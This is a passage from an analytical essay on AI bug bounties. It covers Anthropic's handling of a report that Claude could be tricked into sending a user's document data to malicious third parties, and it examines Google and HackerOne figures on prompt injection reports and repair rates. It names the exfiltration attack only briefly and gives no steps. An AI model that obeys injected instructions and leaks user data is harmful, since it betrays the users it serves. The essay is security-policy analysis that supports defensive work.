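Anthropic can repair a flaw, reject the report, or document the risk and pay the researcher its discretionary $100. The third option fits the view that some weaknesses have no direct repair. The company acknowledges that the report was useful, and users learn to be careful.

A bounty is less suitable when a fix exists. In Rehberger's case, Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that Claude could be tricked into sending information to malicious third parties, and had advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. That was a lot to ask of someone who had only requested a summary of a document, and Anthropic could have restricted the uploads instead.

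A flat $100 also gives researchers little reason to look for risks that a vendor is likely to document. Someone who spends a week on an attack might prefer to publish it, especially after the small payments for flaws in coding agents. But a large award for every documentation change would give researchers too much reason to look for such risks, because a vendor could describe the risks of almost any powerful feature at greater length.

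### How many reports lead to repairs

Brown and Jaycox counted more than 140 reports to Google about generative AI in the first year, and about one in six led a product team to mitigate the problem. The rate was similar across Google's other reward programmes. These early figures suggest that AI flaws aren't generally impossible to repair.

This suggests that a narrowly defined AI bounty can be about as productive as an ordinary one. It doesn't show that Google could fix jailbreaks at the same rate, because Google had excluded them. The numbers are also small, since one-sixth of 140 reports is about 23. And a mitigation may only make an attack less reliable without stopping it.

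Google's more recent figures mostly cover payments. It paid a little over $50,000 for generative AI reports in that first year. In 2025, it paid $890,000 for AI vulnerabilities, including $390,000 through the new AI programme, according to heise online's *Google*. That was about 5 per cent of the $17.1 million it paid for all flaws. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only event in Tokyo that produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. These totals don't separate out prompt injection or show how many flaws Google repaired.

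HackerOne has much more data because it hosts bounties for many companies. It also sells triage and AI security testing, so it benefits when customers worry about a growing number of flaws. Its most quoted figure is a 540 per cent rise in valid prompt injection reports (HackerOne, 2025). In March 2026, it cited the same percentage when it announced a paid service that tests for prompt injection (HackerOne, 2026). The platform data behind the 2025 report ended in June of that year (Bozdemir, 2025, *AI Security Findings Are Growing Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them*), so the March announcement probably repeated an old figure.

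| HackerOne's figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Up 540% | Valid prompt injection reports | Year to June 2025 |
| Up 210% | Valid reports of all AI flaws | Year to June 2025 |
| Up 222% | Valid reports of all AI flaws | Two years to mid-2026 |
| Up 131% | Valid reports of any kind still awaiting a repair | 2024 to 2026 |

Much of the early growth came from more companies inviting such reports. The number of HackerOne programmes that covered AI rose by 270 per cent to 1,121 in 2025. Prompt injection reports multiplied by 6.4 (a 540 per cent increase) while programmes multiplied by 3.7, so the average number of reports per programme still rose by about 73 per cent.

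The 222 per cent figure comes from the company's next annual report, HackerOne (2026). If the 222 and 210 per cent figures use the same baseline and definitions, almost all the growth happened in the first of the two years, and valid AI reports rose only about 4 per cent in the second.

The same report mentions a 455 per cent increase in valid reports of misinformation. Some companies on HackerOne therefore accept findings about false output, which most major AI vendors exclude. HackerOne doesn't give the number of these reports, and it is unclear how many involved an attacker or earned a bounty.

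Reports of all kinds of flaws are arriving faster than companies repair them. Rice (2026) reports in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* that HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76 per cent more than a year earlier. About a quarter were valid, the same share as before, but companies repaired only about 19 per cent more flaws than a year earlier. Rice co-founded HackerOne and ends the article by promoting its validation service, but other companies are also under pressure. Hale (2026) describes in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* how GitHub split its bounty into public and private programmes.

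This pressure strengthens the practical case for narrow rules, since three out of four submissions are already invalid. But the backlog consists of valid reports of all kinds, so it isn't evidence that prompt injection is unusually hard to repair. Bozdemir argues that companies can't keep up with AI findings in particular, but gives no repair rate for them. HackerOne could test the claim by publishing how long prompt injection reports stay open compared with those for ordinary flaws of the same severity.
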